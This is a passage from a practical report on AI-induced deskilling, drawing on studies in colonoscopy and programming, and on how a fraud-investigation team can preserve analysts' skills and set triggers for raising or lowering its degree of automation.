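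A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. The trial counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
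| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but did not clearly keep the gain. Three of the seven did at most 25 procedures in the last phase, so the result for them is less certain. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study a reassuring signal.

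These studies give a team reason to test for loss of skill but not to assume it. They cover a visual task and a few months or years of use. An investigator who stops choosing her own searches for five years might lose more skill, or different skills, but nobody has measured that.

Studies of programmers provide some evidence on how AI help affects learning. In a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This was not the case among users linked to elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to add to their practice rather than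 replace it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. Those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but the result fits the other findings. The important factor seems to be how much of the thinking people still do while help is available.

### How juniors learn when a machine sifts first

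Junior analysts traditionally learned by reading a lot of ordinary material. Say an analyst used to handle 40 alerts a day, or 8,800 in a working year. If a machine now closes 32 of the 40, she sees only 1,760 a year, all of which the machine flagged as suspicious, so she has little chance to learn what harmless traffic looks like.

The analyst may also talk less to experienced colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts described how-to questions going to AI instead of senior staff. Questions about business rules and design still went to senior staff. Most interviewees thought they learned less deeply this way.

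Studies of successful tools can hide this problem. Only experienced analysts used the university security centre's agent, so the results that Banstola and colleagues report don't show what would happen to a student who used it from the first day.

The damage would take years to show. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. It also cites research suggesting that people may not notice their own skills fading, so asking investigators whether they feel out of practice can't replace testing them.

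A reasonable rule is for junior analysts to sift alerts by hand before they rely on automation. The analyst above could take ten unsorted alerts a day for her first six months, decide on each, and then compare her decisions with the machine's output and a senior colleague's view. At five minutes each, this would take about 92 hours. The machine's output makes feedback easier to get than it used to be, as long as she makes her own decision before seeing it.

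### Remedies and what they cost

The costs below are rough estimates for a team of ten investigators who each work 220 days a year.

| Remedy | How it works | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided casework | Each person works one day a month without the machine | 60 days of lost output, if unaided work takes twice as long | People may make errors the machine would have prevented |
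| Rotation | Each person changes role every six months | 200 days, if each change takes ten days of learning | The team loses knowledge of the case |
| Training on machine errors | The team studies the machine's recent mistakes for an hour a month | About 16 days, plus preparation | People prepare for the last mistake, or start to distrust right answers |

None of the studies above compares these remedies, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. Unaided casework is the most direct, since it exercises the skill the team wants to keep. Bainbridge proposed a version of this in which operators took hands-on control for a short period each shift, or used a simulator where that was impossible. Investigators can use closed cases in place of a simulator. In live work, the machine can check the unaided decisions afterwards, which removes much of the risk.

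Rotation takes more resources than the other two combined and best suits junior analysts, who need to see the whole job anyway. They might move from reading documents to interviewing witnesses, then to checking the agent's logs.

Any team can afford to train analysts on machine errors. The training should include suggestions that looked wrong but were right, or analysts will learn to overrule the machine too often. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of training for security analysts, likewise builds exercises around reasoning through an incident, because analysts can lose their skill with a particular tool once they stop using it.

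Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that analysts don't need to know how to build AI tools, but do need to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether the data behind it resemble their own, and what its output represents. The essay does not test whether training analysts to ask these questions improves their judgement.

Whichever remedy the team chooses, it should measure the result. Once or twice a year, each investigator could work through a closed case without the machine and have the work scored. Scores from so few people will be noisy, so the team should look at its average score over several rounds before concluding that skills have faded.

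### When to change the degree of automation

The team set its degrees of automation before launch, partly by guesswork. The measures above are of little use unless somebody has to act on them, so each trigger needs a change and a name. Suitable ones for the fraud team might be:

| Trigger | Change | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators catch fewer than 50 of 100 planted errors | Lower: they must open the source before they can accept a suggestion | Custodian of the tests |
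| The vendor changes the model, or the team rewrites its instructions | Lower: a person confirms every label until the machine passes the old tests again | System owner |
| A decisive document turns up in the discard pile | Lower: the machine stops excluding documents of that kind | Lead investigator |
| Ten overrides in a month point to the same fault | Lower: suggestions of that kind go off until somebody finds the cause | System owner |
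| Checking time falls below what a careful check needs | Give each person fewer items, by moving low-stakes ones to sampled checks | Operations manager |
| Over 1,000 decisions with known answers, reviewers spoil more right answers than they correct, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Raise: review a sample instead of every item | Named executive |

The trigger thresholds should allow for chance. If the investigators' true catch rate is still 62%, the first trigger (fewer than 50 caught out of 100) will go off about one time in 200. If the rate has dropped to 45%, it will go off about four times in five. A trigger set at 60 would go off about three times in ten even if the rate were still 62%, and people would soon ignore it.

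Less automation is not always the right response to a poor catch rate. If a three-arm trial shows that the machine does better alone, as it might when matching payments to purchase orders, reviewing fewer items may be sensible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that, in a high-volume queue, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than having a person approve every item, though nobody has tested this directly. If the law or the team's own list reserves a decision for a person, the team cannot review fewer items and has to improve the evidence on the screen or give people more time.

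Lowering the level of automation should be quicker than raising it. Any investigator on duty should be able to switch a suggestion off for the day and explain afterwards. Raising the level should require test results and the signature of someone who will answer for the consequences and does not gain from the hours saved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly recommends recording who decided each time a machine is given more authority. The approval could lapse after a year unless the person who signed it renews it.

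The team also needs enough people to work with less automation. If it has shrunk from ten investigators to three because the machine does most of the reading, an order to confirm every label by hand will only make them click through the labels faster. The team should rehearse for half a day every few months, measuring how much work the remaining investigators can do at the lower automation setting and agreeing which work would wait. If they can handle only a tenth of the queue, the company needs to decide, before a reduction is triggered, whether to hire, arrange outside help or accept the delay.
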